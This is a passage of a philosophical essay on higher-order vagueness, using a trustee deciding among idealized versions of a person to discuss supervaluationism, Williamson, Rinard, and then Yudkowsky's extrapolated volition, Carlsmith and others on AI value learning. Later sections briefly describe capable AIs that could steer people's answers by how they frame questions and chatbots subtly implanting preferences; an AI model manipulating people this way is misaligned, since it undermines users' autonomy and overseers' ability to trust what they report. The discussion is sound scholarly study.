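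In the six-row example, suppose rows 1 and 2 are clearly admissible, rows 3 to 5 are arguable, and row 6, which removes Nora's attachments, is clearly inadmissible. The schooling is determinately permitted because the first five rows all endorse it. Famine relief fails wherever the boundary is drawn because row 1 rejects it. Restoring the house passes if row 5 is excluded and fails if it is included, so it is unsettled whether the trustee may do it.

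### Borderline cases of borderline cases

This answer assumes it is settled which lines are acceptable. But if a line at 1,000 years is acceptable, it is hard to see why a line one day later wouldn't be. "Acceptable line" seems vague in the same way as "admissible".

Philosophers study this with an operator D, read "determinately" or "definitely". If R(x) means that reflection of length x is admissible, then DR(x) means that it is determinately admissible. A length is borderline if it is neither determinately admissible nor determinately inadmissible:

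¬DR(x) and ¬D¬R(x).

D can also apply to sentences that already contain it. DDR(x) means that x is determinately determinately admissible, so it is clear that x is a clear case. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of baldness and James has slightly less hair. It might then be unclear whether James is borderline or just bald, which would make him a borderline case of a borderline case. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called *higher-order vagueness*, and Fine sees no natural place for the orders to stop.

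#### How a finite series runs out

A supervaluationist can explain why nobody finds a sharp drop from admissible to inadmissible lengths by saying that borderline lengths lie between them. But nobody finds a sharp drop from the determinately admissible lengths to the rest either, so the same explanation calls for borderline cases there as well, and again at every further order. Philosophers state each of these demands as a *gap principle*. Writing Dⁿ for n repetitions of D, the principle for order n is

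DDⁿR(x) → ¬D¬DⁿR(x + 1).

For n = 0, this means that if one length is determinately admissible, the next is not determinately inadmissible.

In *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*, Fara (2003) argued that supervaluationists cannot accept all the gap principles for a finite series. Her argument uses *D-introduction*, the inference from any sentence P to "determinately P". This inference is natural for supervaluationists, who take "determinately" to mean "it is true that". If P is true, it seems that "it is true that P" must be true too.

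*Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness* (Cobreros 2011) gives the proof for a series of any size, but four lengths are enough to show how it works. Length 1 is admissible and length 4 is not.

1. Length 4 is inadmissible, so by D-introduction it is determinately inadmissible: D¬R(4).
2. By the gap principle for n = 0, length 3 is not determinately admissible: ¬DR(3). D-introduction gives D¬DR(3).
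3. By the principle for n = 1, length 2 is not determinately determinately admissible: ¬DDR(2). D-introduction gives D¬DDR(2).
4. By the principle for n = 2, the same is true of length 1 one order higher: ¬DDDR(1).
5. But length 1 is admissible, so three uses of D-introduction give DDDR(1), which contradicts step 4.

Each order of vagueness requires a new borderline case between the clear cases at the two ends. Here there are only two lengths between the ends, but the three gap principles require three moves down the series. In general, a series of *m* lengths produces a contradiction after *m* − 1 moves.

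The day-by-day series would need about 365 million moves, so the proof doesn't affect someone who accepts only three or four orders of vagueness. It is a problem only for those who think that the boundary is vague at every order and explain the vagueness at each order by a gap.

#### Ways to resist the argument

Cobreros gives up D-introduction. On his account, a sentence is true relative to one way of drawing the line if it holds on every line that is acceptable relative to that one. A sentence can pass this test while the claim that it is determinately true fails, because the sentence may fail on further lines that are acceptable relative to those. The gap principles are then consistent, as he shows with a series of four, because a borderline case need not be a clear borderline case. One length can therefore be the borderline case for several orders at once. This fits how people argue,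 since they often disagree about whether a case is borderline at all.

Others deny that the orders of vagueness go on forever. In *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, Wright (2010) argues that belief in higher-order vagueness comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. Diana Raffman observes that people don't ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. That is weak evidence against higher-order vagueness, because people also avoid phrases that are meaningful but confusing, and a trustee can still wonder whether it is clear that row 6 is out.

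On Susanne Bobzien's view, every borderline case is also a borderline borderline case, and so on at every higher order, which makes all the orders coincide. In *Modelling higher-order vagueness*, Keefe (2015) argues that Bobzien's framework does not fit the structure of vagueness. If Bobzien were right, a trustee would not need to worry about higher orders. In logics of the kind she uses, whatever is clear is also clearly clear, so if row 6 is clearly out, doubts at higher orders can't bring it back in.

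Keefe's defence of supervaluationism accepts that the theory's central term is vague. She argues that we can use vague language to explain vague language without being viciously circular or trivial. There is then no precise set of acceptable lines, and so no sharp edge. But she keeps D-introduction because, according to *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, she holds that a valid argument is one that preserves truth on every acceptable line. So, by Fara's argument, she still cannot place a gap at every order of a finite series.

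Keefe's defence seems reasonable for a theory of meaning. We can explain "reddish" using "red" even though both words are vague. But a trustee wants to know whether she may restore the house. Telling her that it depends on which lines are acceptable, and that it is vague which ones are, doesn't answer her question.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can know

Timothy Williamson argues in his 1994 book on vagueness that vague words have sharp boundaries, as the sorites seems to force us to accept, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where those boundaries lie. On this view, there would be a last admissible day of solitude, but we could not identify it however long we thought about it.

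He explains the ignorance with a *margin for error*. If the trustee knows that *n* days are admissible, then *n* + 1 days must be admissible too, because otherwise she would be right only by luck. But she may not know that *n* + 1 days are admissible, so the sorites doesn't restart. Fara's argument doesn't apply either if "determinately" means something like "knowably", because D-introduction would then let us infer from any truth that it is knowable, and a sharp but hidden boundary is a counterexample.

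Many philosophers find it incredible that the loose way people use words could fix the exact day on which childhood ends. Williamson replies that the threshold depends on the habits of many speakers, in ways as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. This reply is weaker for "admissible idealization", because very few people use the phrase. A moral realist could answer that moral facts determine the boundary, but a subjectivist can't appeal to such facts.

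If Williamson is right, the trustee faces ordinary uncertainty. She can estimate the probability that row 5 lies inside the boundary and weigh it against the stakes. If there is no hidden fact about where the boundary lies, it is less clear what such a probability would measure.

### Rinard's problem with the edges of a set

Philosophers who study degrees of belief face the same difficulty. Few people could give an exact probability that they will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow, so some philosophers represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a slightly different probability to finding one. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, objects that the resulting range still needs exact endpoints. Choosing 0.0001 rather than 0.000121 as the top of the range seems as arbitrary as choosing a single probability. The trustee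 has a similar problem, because replacing the one correct idealization of Nora with a set of them requires her to decide where the set ends.

Rinard argues that the usual ways of blurring the endpoints only move the sharp line. If we add borderline cases at every order, there is still a sharp line between the cases that are clear at all orders and those that are borderline at some order. If we instead let claims be true to any degree from 0 to 1, a sharp line separates the claims that are true to degree 1 from those that fall just short.

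Rinard concludes that the only way out is to deny that every case fits into such a scheme, however many categories it has. Some numbers are clearly above a person's confidence in the clover and some clearly are not, but it is impossible to sort all numbers into those for which the claim "this number is above the person's confidence" is as true as it could be and those for which it isn't. She means this as a claim about belief itself, not about what we can find out. A serious drawback is that her view requires a non-classical logic without the law that every claim is either true or has a true negation. She doesn't fully defend the view, but presents it as what we must accept if we want no sharp lines at all.

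The trustee can use another of Rinard's ideas without accepting that conclusion. On what she calls the *minimal interpretation*, a range accurately describes a person if, roughly, their confidence lies somewhere inside it, so any wider range that contains an accurate one is also accurate. For the clover, 0 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.5 can both be accurate, and if Rinard is right about sharp lines, there may be no narrowest accurate range. Similarly, the trustee can look for a *cover*, a set that clearly contains every admissible idealization and perhaps some others. If every member of one cover endorses the schooling, the schooling passes wherever the boundary lies. Rows 1 to 5 form such a cover as long as row 6 is clearly out.

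Rinard also discusses the *forced march*, in which someone considers a series of ranges, each slightly narrower than the last, and has to say whether each one is still accurate. She seems to have to draw a sharp line at the point where she stops saying yes. Rinard replies that she can stop saying yes without implying that the answer is now no, for example by falling silent when silence doesn't suggest a no. The trustee could do the same if someone asked her about Nora's solitude one day at a time. But the trustee also has savings to manage, and if she says and does nothing, the money stays in the bank, so her silence has the same effect as a veto.

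### Four ways to act on a vague boundary

A person who has to act could stipulate a sharp line, include every idealization that is not clearly excluded, let "permitted" be vague too, or give each idealization a degree of admissibility. The table applies these responses to Nora, again with rows 1 and 2 clearly in, rows 3 to 5 arguable, and row 6 clearly out except where noted. The graded response uses invented degrees of 1 for rows 1 and 2, 0.8 for rows 3 and 4, 0.5 for row 5 and 0.1 for row 6.

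| Response | Schooling | House | Famine relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulate a line after row 2, 3 or 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Stipulate a line after row 5 | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Widest set not clearly excluded | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| The same, if row 6 is arguable too | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Vague permission | Clearly permitted | Borderline | Clearly not permitted |
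| Graded admissibility | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

#### Stipulate a line

The trustee can stipulate a line, as legislators do when they set a voting age of 18 even though good judgement develops gradually. A stipulated line gives a definite answer for every option and removes the worry about further orders of vagueness. She cannot defend it as the true line, because she is choosing it rather than discovering what "admissible" already meant. She can still compare it with other lines for simplicity and for how well it respects the clear cases.

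The drawback is that an arbitrary choice may settle a substantive question. If the line moves from just before row 5 to just after it, the house comes off the list. The trustee would have no better reason for her choice than a legislator has for setting a legal age at 18 rather than 19. But a legislator applies one age to everybody, whereas the trustee could choose the line with Nora's house in mind. She can reduce that danger by fixing the line before she sees any rankings.

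#### Use the widest set

The trustee could exclude only the idealizations that are clearly inadmissible. She would then never act against a version of Nora who might deserve a say. Someone who adopted the unanimity rule out of caution would naturally read "every acceptable idealization" this way. Supervaluationism also leads to this policy if the trustee acts only on what is determinately permitted.

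But the arguable cases are usually the strange ones, and each strange version of Nora has a full veto. It is unclear whether the Nora in row 5 belongs in the set, yet the house fails as if she certainly did. The rule also depends on the word "clearly", so it doesn't escape the higher-order vagueness that the trustee wanted to avoid.

#### Let permission be vague

On this response, she reports that the schooling is clearly permitted, that famine relief clearly isn't, and that the house is a borderline case. This follows Keefe's approach most closely and avoids claiming more precision than the concept has.

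It works well here because the trustee has a clearly permitted option, which is to pay for the schooling. If the house were the only alternative to the bank, she would need a further rule. If she acts only on what is clearly permitted, she is back to using the widest set. If she acts on anything that is not clearly forbidden, the house is allowed. She could also use her own discretion in borderline cases, but then she would be substituting her judgement for Nora's wherever Nora's is unclear.

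#### Grade admissibility

She could weight each objection by the degree to which its row is admissible. An option's score is then 1 minus the highest degree among the rows that reject it. The house scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the strongest objection to it comes from row 5. The schooling scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because only row 6 rejects it. This matches a standard rule in many-valued logic: a claim that several things are all true is only as true as the least true of them. Unlike the result of a majority vote, the score doesn't change if someone splits row 6 into two similar rows with the same degree.

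Grading admissibility lets the trustee treat a barely admissible version of Nora as barely relevant, which seems sensible. However, the trustee still needs a minimum score for acting, and a threshold of 0.7 is as arbitrary as a line drawn after row 5. The scores themselves are also hard to justify, since nobody can say why row 5 should get 0.5 rather than 0.55.

Degrees also lose the penumbral connections that Fine wanted to keep. Suppose the trustee is sure she should consult Nora either as she was at thirty or as she was at sixty, but not both, and nothing settles which, so each gets 0.5. An option that both Noras reject is vetoed wherever the line falls, so it should score 0, but the rule gives it 0.5. If the degrees were probabilities that each Nora is the right one, the trustee could avoid this mistake, because she would be certain that the right Nora objects. Grading therefore makes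 most sense on Williamson's view, where the probabilities can be about a boundary that exists but is hidden. Stephen Schiffer, by contrast, denies that the usual rules of probability apply to uncertainty that comes from vagueness.

### How repeated caution empties the list

The argument for using the widest set can be repeated for the next row. A trustee who is unsure whether row 5 is admissible includes it to be safe. At first she is confident that row 6 is inadmissible. But some thoughtful people regard attachments as biases that a person might outgrow, so she begins to doubt that row 6 is *clearly* inadmissible. If doubt was a good reason to include row 5, it seems to be a good reason to include row 6 too.

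| The trustee admits a row unless it is | Rows admitted | Options endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than clearly admissible | 1–2 | Schooling, house |
| Clearly inadmissible | 1–5 | Schooling |
| Clearly clearly inadmissible | 1–6 | None |

Anything clearly clearly inadmissible is also clearly inadmissible, so each further order of caution can add idealizations to the set but never remove them. As idealizations are added, the list of endorsed options stays the same or shrinks.

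The process could go much further in the series of days. Cobreros notes that Fara's argument also works in reverse, starting from the clearly admissible end. If there is a gap at every order and D-introduction holds, each further order of caution has to let in at least one more day. After about 365 million orders, the Nora who spent a million years alone would have a veto too. Giving up D-introduction removes the proof that this must happen, but Cobreros's logic doesn't prevent an anxious trustee from widening the set in practice.

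One way to halt the process is to hold that some procedures are absolutely inadmissible, meaning inadmissible at every order, just as a man with no hair at all is absolutely bald. A blow to the head is a plausible example. The trustee could then exclude only these procedures. Rinard's objection still applies, since a sharp line would separate the absolutely inadmissible procedures from the rest. The remaining set would also be enormous, and its members would probably agree on very little.

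It seems better to stop after one order of vagueness, or at most two. Fine remarks that our intuitions seem to run out after the second or third order, so a trustee who asks whether row 6 is clearly clearly clearly out is unlikely to learn anything from the answer. Stopping there is a stipulation, but continuing is risky because each extra order that protects Nora from an action she might reject also makes the trustee more likely to leave her with a default she would reject.

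### When the vagueness makes no difference

A vague boundary matters only if a borderline row is *pivotal*, meaning that admitting it changes the list of endorsed options. Rows 3 and 4 are not pivotal once rows 1 and 2 are in, because the only option either of them rejects is famine relief, which row 1 already removes. The trustee would never need to decide whether to admit rows 3 and 4 if they were the only borderline rows and rows 5 and 6 were clearly out.

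She can check this without finding the boundary. She chooses a narrow set that any acceptable boundary would contain and a wide set that would contain any acceptable boundary. Any boundary between the two gives a list at least as long as the wide set's and no longer than the narrow set's. If both sets endorse the same options, so does every set in between. For Nora, rows 1 and 2 endorse the schooling and the house, while rows 1 to 5 endorse only the schooling, so the dispute over the arguable rows affects only the house.

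Higher-order vagueness is often harmless in the same way. Suppose the solitary Nora endorses an option at every length of reflection up to 20,000 years, then rejects it. If the acceptable lines run from 10 to 1,000 years, the option passes. It also passes if the upper limit is 1,500 or 5,000 years, so the trustee doesn't need to know exactly where the borderline cases end. An option that Nora rejects after two years fails wherever they end. The trustee's choice of line matters only for options on which Nora changes her mind near the disputed lengths.

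The trustee may be able to remove the problem by changing the options. Suppose she spends three quarters of the savings on schooling and gives the rest to famine relief, and that each part earns a proportional share of its full score. The scores for rows 1 to 6 are then 2.75, 3.25, 3.75, 0.75, 2.75 and 0.5. All six Noras prefer this to leaving the money in the bank, including the one whose admissibility was in doubt. The calculation fails if three quarters of an education is worth much less than three quarters of the value of a whole one. But if the nephew can make up the difference, the trustee can act without deciding whether row 6 is inside the boundary.

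## Who fixes the boundary

The trustee split the savings, so she didn't have to decide whether row 6 is inside the boundary. If the bank allowed only one payment to one recipient, somebody would have to decide whether the Nora without attachments has a veto. The trustee could look for instructions from Nora, or ask what Nora would have said after some reflection. The lawyers who designed the trust could have fixed the boundary in advance. If an AI predicts the rankings, the trustee could let it choose which ones count. She could also follow a rule that the public had agreed on.

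| Who decides | Source of authority | Errors they can correct | Errors they lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person as they are | The values are theirs | A procedure they can already see is wrong for them | Their present ignorance and prejudices about how to think |
| The person after some reflection | They know more and are arguably still the same person | Mistakes the actual person would admit once informed | Faults in the first round of reflection that it also taught them to approve |
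| The designers of the procedure | Someone has to start, and they answer for the result | Faults that show up in testing | Assumptions they all share and never think to test |
| The system carrying it out | Superior knowledge and skill, if it has them | Slips in reasoning and consequences nobody else foresaw | Biases from its training, once people can no longer follow its reasoning |
| A public process | The people affected have a say | The private biases of designers | Prejudices most people share, and the effects of how the organisers put the question |

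### The regress

The reflective Nora seems the most promising candidate, since she has had time to notice mistakes that the actual Nora would miss. But the trustee has to decide what reflection involves before she can consult her. In row 2 Nora has a year to think, while in row 5 she is vividly acquainted with everyone affected, and these two Noras may disagree about whether row 6 should count. If the trustee asks a third idealized Nora to settle it, she has to choose a procedure for producing the third one, which raises the same question. However many idealized Noras she consults, she will have chosen the last procedure without advice from any of them.

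When a reader suggested that a few unusually wise people might have better goals than humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky replied that we can't define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser, because that definition is circular. We can ask which definition we would choose if we knew more and thought faster. We can then ask the people we would have become the same question, and repeat this until the answers stop changing. This works only because "knew more" and "thought faster" don't depend on a definition of wisdom, and someone still has to choose those conditions and decide what they mean.

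If someone always deferred to their idealized self, the regress would never end. They would be like the fully informed woman waiting to find out what she will do. Yudkowsky wanted people to invent their own philosophies partly for this reason. He feared that they might otherwise ask their extrapolated volitions for guidance and learn only that asking was the one method they knew.

### Stopping at the person as they are

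The trustee can consult the actual Nora without idealizing her, at least while she is awake. If Nora had written "ignore any version of me that no longer loves my family", the trustee could exclude row 6 on her authority, and the regress would end with something she actually wrote.

Most people leave no such instructions because they have never thought about questions like whether their idealized selves should hear argument P before argument Q. To ask Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred how to extrapolate his wishes, someone would first have to explain extrapolation to him. That teacher would have to choose the facts, the examples and their order, so by the time Fred endorsed a procedure, he would already have gone through a short idealization that someone else designed. His present wishes can still rule out some results, such as a solar system covered in paperclips, but they don't determine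 which procedure to use.

Other people have conflicting views about which idealizations of their own values should count. Nora might say one day that she thinks most clearly after talking to her sister, and another day that her sister can talk her into anything. The trustee could ask which remark she stands by. But Nora would have to reflect to answer, and her answer may depend on whether her sister is in the room.

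A person's answer may also depend on who asks and how. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, imagines a very capable AI that is unsure whether some way of influencing people counts as manipulation. It could ask them, but it might be able to predict that they would give opposite answers depending on how it presented the question. It would then be choosing their answer when it chose the presentation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with today's chatbots. After a long conversation, it is hard to tell which preferences users would have reported unprompted and which they accepted because the model suggested them. Users may therefore be satisfied because the system understood them or because it subtly manipulated them.

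The trustee could ask Nora the same question in several ways and rely only on answers that stay the same. This would protect her against a single slanted question, but the trustee would still have to choose the wordings.

A person's present endorsement works better for refusing a procedure than for choosing one. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. Fred doesn't need a theory of reflection to protest, and his protest stops the politician without requiring anyone to pick an alternative. Yudkowsky makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, and he doesn't think a very powerful helper should always give in when someone insists. If Fred orders a genie to stop warning him and grant a dangerous wish, the genie doesn't help him by obeying.

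### The initial dynamic and its replacement

Someone has to choose a first procedure without an idealized person's advice. Yudkowsky gives this task to the designers and tries to limit how much depends on them. They supply an initial dynamic that only needs to be satisfactory, because its main purpose is to work out what dynamic people would want in its place. The replacement could be a better way of extrapolating people's wishes, or something that doesn't extrapolate wishes at all, such as a constitution or a legislative procedure.

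The first version has to be precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complicated questions. The designers could spend years testing and adjusting it, and it could make obvious improvements to itself before attempting a complete replacement. The designers don't have to know the final answer, just as a person can hire a good architect without being able to design the house.

#### When the starting point matters

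A simple model shows how much the designers' choice might matter. Suppose the only thing to settle is how many years Nora should reflect. A Nora who has reflected for *t* years recommends a new length, *f*(*t*), and the system adopts her recommendation and asks again. Suppose

*f*(*t*) = 10 + *t*/2.

If the designers start with no reflection, the recommendations are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on. If they start with 100 years, the recommendations are 60, 40, 30 and so on. Both sequences approach 20, so the designers can be badly wrong at the start without affecting the result.

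Now suppose that any Nora who has reflected for less than 30 years recommends 5 years, and any Nora who has reflected for longer recommends 100. Designers who start with 10 years end at 5, and designers who start with 50 end at 100. Both results are stable, since the five-year Nora recommends 5 years and the hundred-year Nora recommends 100. The designers need to start on the right side of 30 years, though they don't need to guess the exact number. Neither Nora can tell them which side is right without favouring her own.

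Yudkowsky admits that, under his proposal, different satisfactory starting points might lead to different self-consistent endpoints or all to essentially the same one. He suggests that the system could survey the possible starting points and endpoints to see whether one is obviously best, relying on what humane philosophers would think of them. If several endpoints remain, each best by its own standard, he is content as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

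That attitude is reasonable if the main aim is to avoid disaster and every endpoint avoids it. It works less well for drawing a boundary, because the humane philosophers are themselves extrapolated and their opinions may depend on the dynamic that extrapolates them. The trustee had the same problem with two sets of procedures, each of which led to approval only of itself. She could admit both endpoints and act only where they agree, but she would then have to decide which starting points were satisfactory enough for their endpoints to count.

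#### Handing over the decision

Yudkowsky also admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Even well-meaning designers who base the system on everyone's wishes must choose how to do so, and their choice affects the result. He adds that a bird singing outside their window might affect it too. But the designers can foresee some effects of their choices, which gives them a responsibility the bird doesn't have. He accepts that they must not exploit their position.

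He tests their restraint with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. Advising them to adopt his values would be useless. He would want them to distrust their present opinions, extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and include all of humanity. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he tries to follow it.

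This test rules out a designer who builds in their own moral code. It leaves much of the boundary undecided, because people who agree on "let everyone learn the facts" may still disagree about whether losing an attachment counts as learning. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether two equally cautious projects would have anything left to fight over.

#### Keeping replacement possible

One reason to prefer a starting point is that it leaves more replacements available. This reason doesn't depend on the endpoint. Yudkowsky uses it to argue against a system that extrapolates each person separately and gives everyone their own wish. Under such a system, nobody could revise the rules for how people affect one another or who counts as a person. A collective system could later become an individual one, but he thinks the reverse is impossible.

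His example is an infant, whose mind may contain no wish to grow into an adult human, so a system that extrapolated it in isolation might turn it into something else. Adults might want to prevent this, but a purely individual system would not count their wishes. He thinks a later civilization might disagree with those adults, and he doesn't want the starting point to settle the matter.

Yudkowsky concedes that, from a collective starting point, 80% of people might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure that they grew up selfish. He still refuses to include a list of inalienable rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. A critic could reply that seven good rights might be worth three bad ones. That reply is stronger if a majority can correct the bad rights later than if the list is permanent.

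Unanimity does badly by this standard because any Nora already in the set can block a change to it. A trustee who wants to be able to correct her first boundary would need a different rule.

### The Last Judge

An initial dynamic might work as its designers intended and still lead to something terrible. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to review the predicted outcome before it becomes irrevocable. The judge could only approve or reject the outcome. Asking for changes would let the judge steer the future, and Yudkowsky thinks the designers may stop the process but not steer it.

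But if the designers try a new dynamic after each refusal, they can steer the result by continuing until they get an outcome they like. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he equates to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give 4 bits, and he would regard that many as a sign that the designers were incompetent.

1.6 bits is very little control over humanity's whole future, but it could be total control in a smaller case. Suppose one plausible boundary sends Nora's money to the schooling, a second to the house and a third to famine relief. A judge who may refuse twice can get whichever result she prefers by waiting for it.

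Yudkowsky puts similar limits on a system that searches for a workable dynamic by itself. It should look only for coherence, consider few alternatives, accept the first adequate one, and never force people's wishes to agree. In his example, the system may vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation, but not every possible order. If nothing works, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything coherent enough to act on.

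#### A veto for the past

Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had abolished slavery everywhere, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He is certain that even a very good future would contain something that would horrify people alive now.

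A horrified Last Judge may therefore be refusing an improvement, like the slave owner who would have found his reformed self monstrous. She could ask the system to explain, but a long explanation would change her. A system that can predict humanity's future wishes could probably also predict which explanation would persuade her. Without an explanation, she would judge with the prejudices of her time.

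In the infants example, Yudkowsky imagines the Last Judge seeing grieving parents alongside wise-sounding arguments that their children were right to become something other than human. He doubts that he could answer ten such questions without a mistake. But he doesn't think going ahead without looking would be safe either, because his general rule is to trust nothing until it has been shown to work better than one's own judgement. He leaves open whether a finished theory would require a Last Judge.

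Refusing also costs far more when the default is extinction than when Nora's money merely stays in the bank.

### Leaving it to the system

An AI that predicts what people would want will meet cases its designers never considered, and it may have to draw part of the boundary itself. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks AIs will often have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, much as philosophers do when they test a theory of knowledge or right action on a strange example. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to this question, but we may still want the AI to extend them our way, even if we can't say what that is.

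Carlsmith calls this *human-like philosophy*, meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Deciding whether a Nora without attachments is still an idealization of Nora seems to require it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do it eventually, since they could work out how humans would extend a concept. He thinks it will be harder to make sure they are disposed to extend it that way rather than in some way of their own.

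The phrase "on reflection" brings back the regress. Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different kinds of philosophy even after reflecting, and he compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow, but he answers neither. So his account leaves others to decide whose reflection counts, and describes what the system should aim for after they have decided.

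Carlsmith also thinks people can postpone much of the problem. He would start with AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and later use their help on questions that need a finer grasp of human concepts. He doesn't want anyone to build an AI that reflects without limit and then rules the world according to its conclusions. Many philosophical mistakes can be corrected, and he worries most about those that could send humanity permanently down the wrong path.

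The problem of manipulation is harder to postpone, because capable AIs will be influencing people while those people are still trying to correct them. Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of philosophical reasoning in practice, finding better ways to evaluate it, and letting AIs reflect or even modify themselves in a contained setting to see what happens. He doesn't report results from any of these research directions.

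#### Can anyone check the system's philosophy?

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to check. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, without marking them down merely for disagreeing. The best AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

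The other plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning different general approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. They would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then trust those AIs on moral questions.

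Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%, but admits that the plans might fail. An ideal Kantian might reason no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian, in which case a series of ever more skilful AIs could split into camps and never converge. The best way to reason about checkable questions might also be a poor way to reason about morality. For example, an AI that forecast well because it ignored sentiment might treat Nora's love for her nephew as a source of error.

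Bentham's Bulldog argues in the post that if moral truths depend on our attitudes, they should be easier for an AI to discover, because what we would care about under certain conditions is a matter of fact. This is right once someone has specified the conditions. An AI could perhaps predict all six of Nora's rankings perfectly, but it could not work out from the predictions alone which of the six to count.

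### A public process

A public process could give the boundary an authority that designers and machines lack. Edelman and colleagues point out that a person's preferences alone don't determine what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice, which helps explain why some outside judgement is needed.

They want AI systems and institutions to use *thick models of value*, which record how a person's values fit together and what justifies them, as well as what the person prefers. One test they describe is whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting an error or omission. A more comprehensive value might also settle a conflict between old ones, as respect might explain when to put honesty first and when to put tact first. The trustee could use this test to ask what mistake the Nora of row 6 corrected by giving up her attachments. But people who disagree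 about row 6 will probably also disagree about whether loving one's own family more than strangers is a mistake.

Their most developed example is *moral graph elicitation*, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion, and on reflection cared about giving the girl a chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser in that situation. These judgements form a network, which an algorithm uses to find the values that the group considers wisest.

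According to Edelman and colleagues, 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is evidence that people can accept such a process, which matters for its authority, but not that the winning values were wiser or that a different interviewer would have found the same ones. Before anyone took part, the interview's designers had also chosen to filter out ideological slogans and values that are only a means to something else. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical and list distinguishing moral assistance from manipulation as an open problem.

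A public rule would protect Nora from a trustee with a favourite cause, because it would apply to every patient in her position. It would also let people who have never met her decide how much her attachments matter.

### Fixed rules from the developers

AI developers already write down some of the values they want their systems to follow. Edelman and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, as examples of putting values into plain text. They object that a principle such as "be helpful" leaves unclear what a model should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing might help the student learn.

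An instruction to respect what users would endorse on reflection would have the same problem. The model would still have to decide which kind of reflection counted, so the developers would have left it to draw part of the boundary. Publishing the instruction would let outsiders see and criticise what the developers were aiming for, but it would not show that the model interpreted the instruction consistently or acted on it.

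In the workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) prefer a fixed floor that no population's preferences can override. They think an AI should aim to be competent within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to people's different values above the floor. They want the floor fixed because majorities can endorse bad norms, and they think a fair process for choosing norms doesn't guarantee good ones. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Asking people to reflect first might change that result, but it couldn't guarantee a change.

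They object that coherent extrapolated volition makes everything depend on what people would want. If idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception, an AI following the extrapolation would deceive, but an AI following their proposal would not. In Nora's case, a trustee bound by the floor could not tell the nephew a comforting lie, even if all six Noras endorsed it.

This limits what the trustee may do, but it doesn't determine which idealized versions of Nora she should consult. Kazeev and Phan want to judge competence by results, but they say the user's goal determines which results matter. Nora's idealizations disagree about her goal, and all three uses of her savings can be honest, lawful and well informed.

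Critics may also say that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it is judged against something outside people's preferences, such as whether a claim is true or whether officials apply a law predictably. They concede that choosing such standards is itself part of a tradition. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They argue for this arrangement but don't test it, and someone would still have to decide which challenges succeed.
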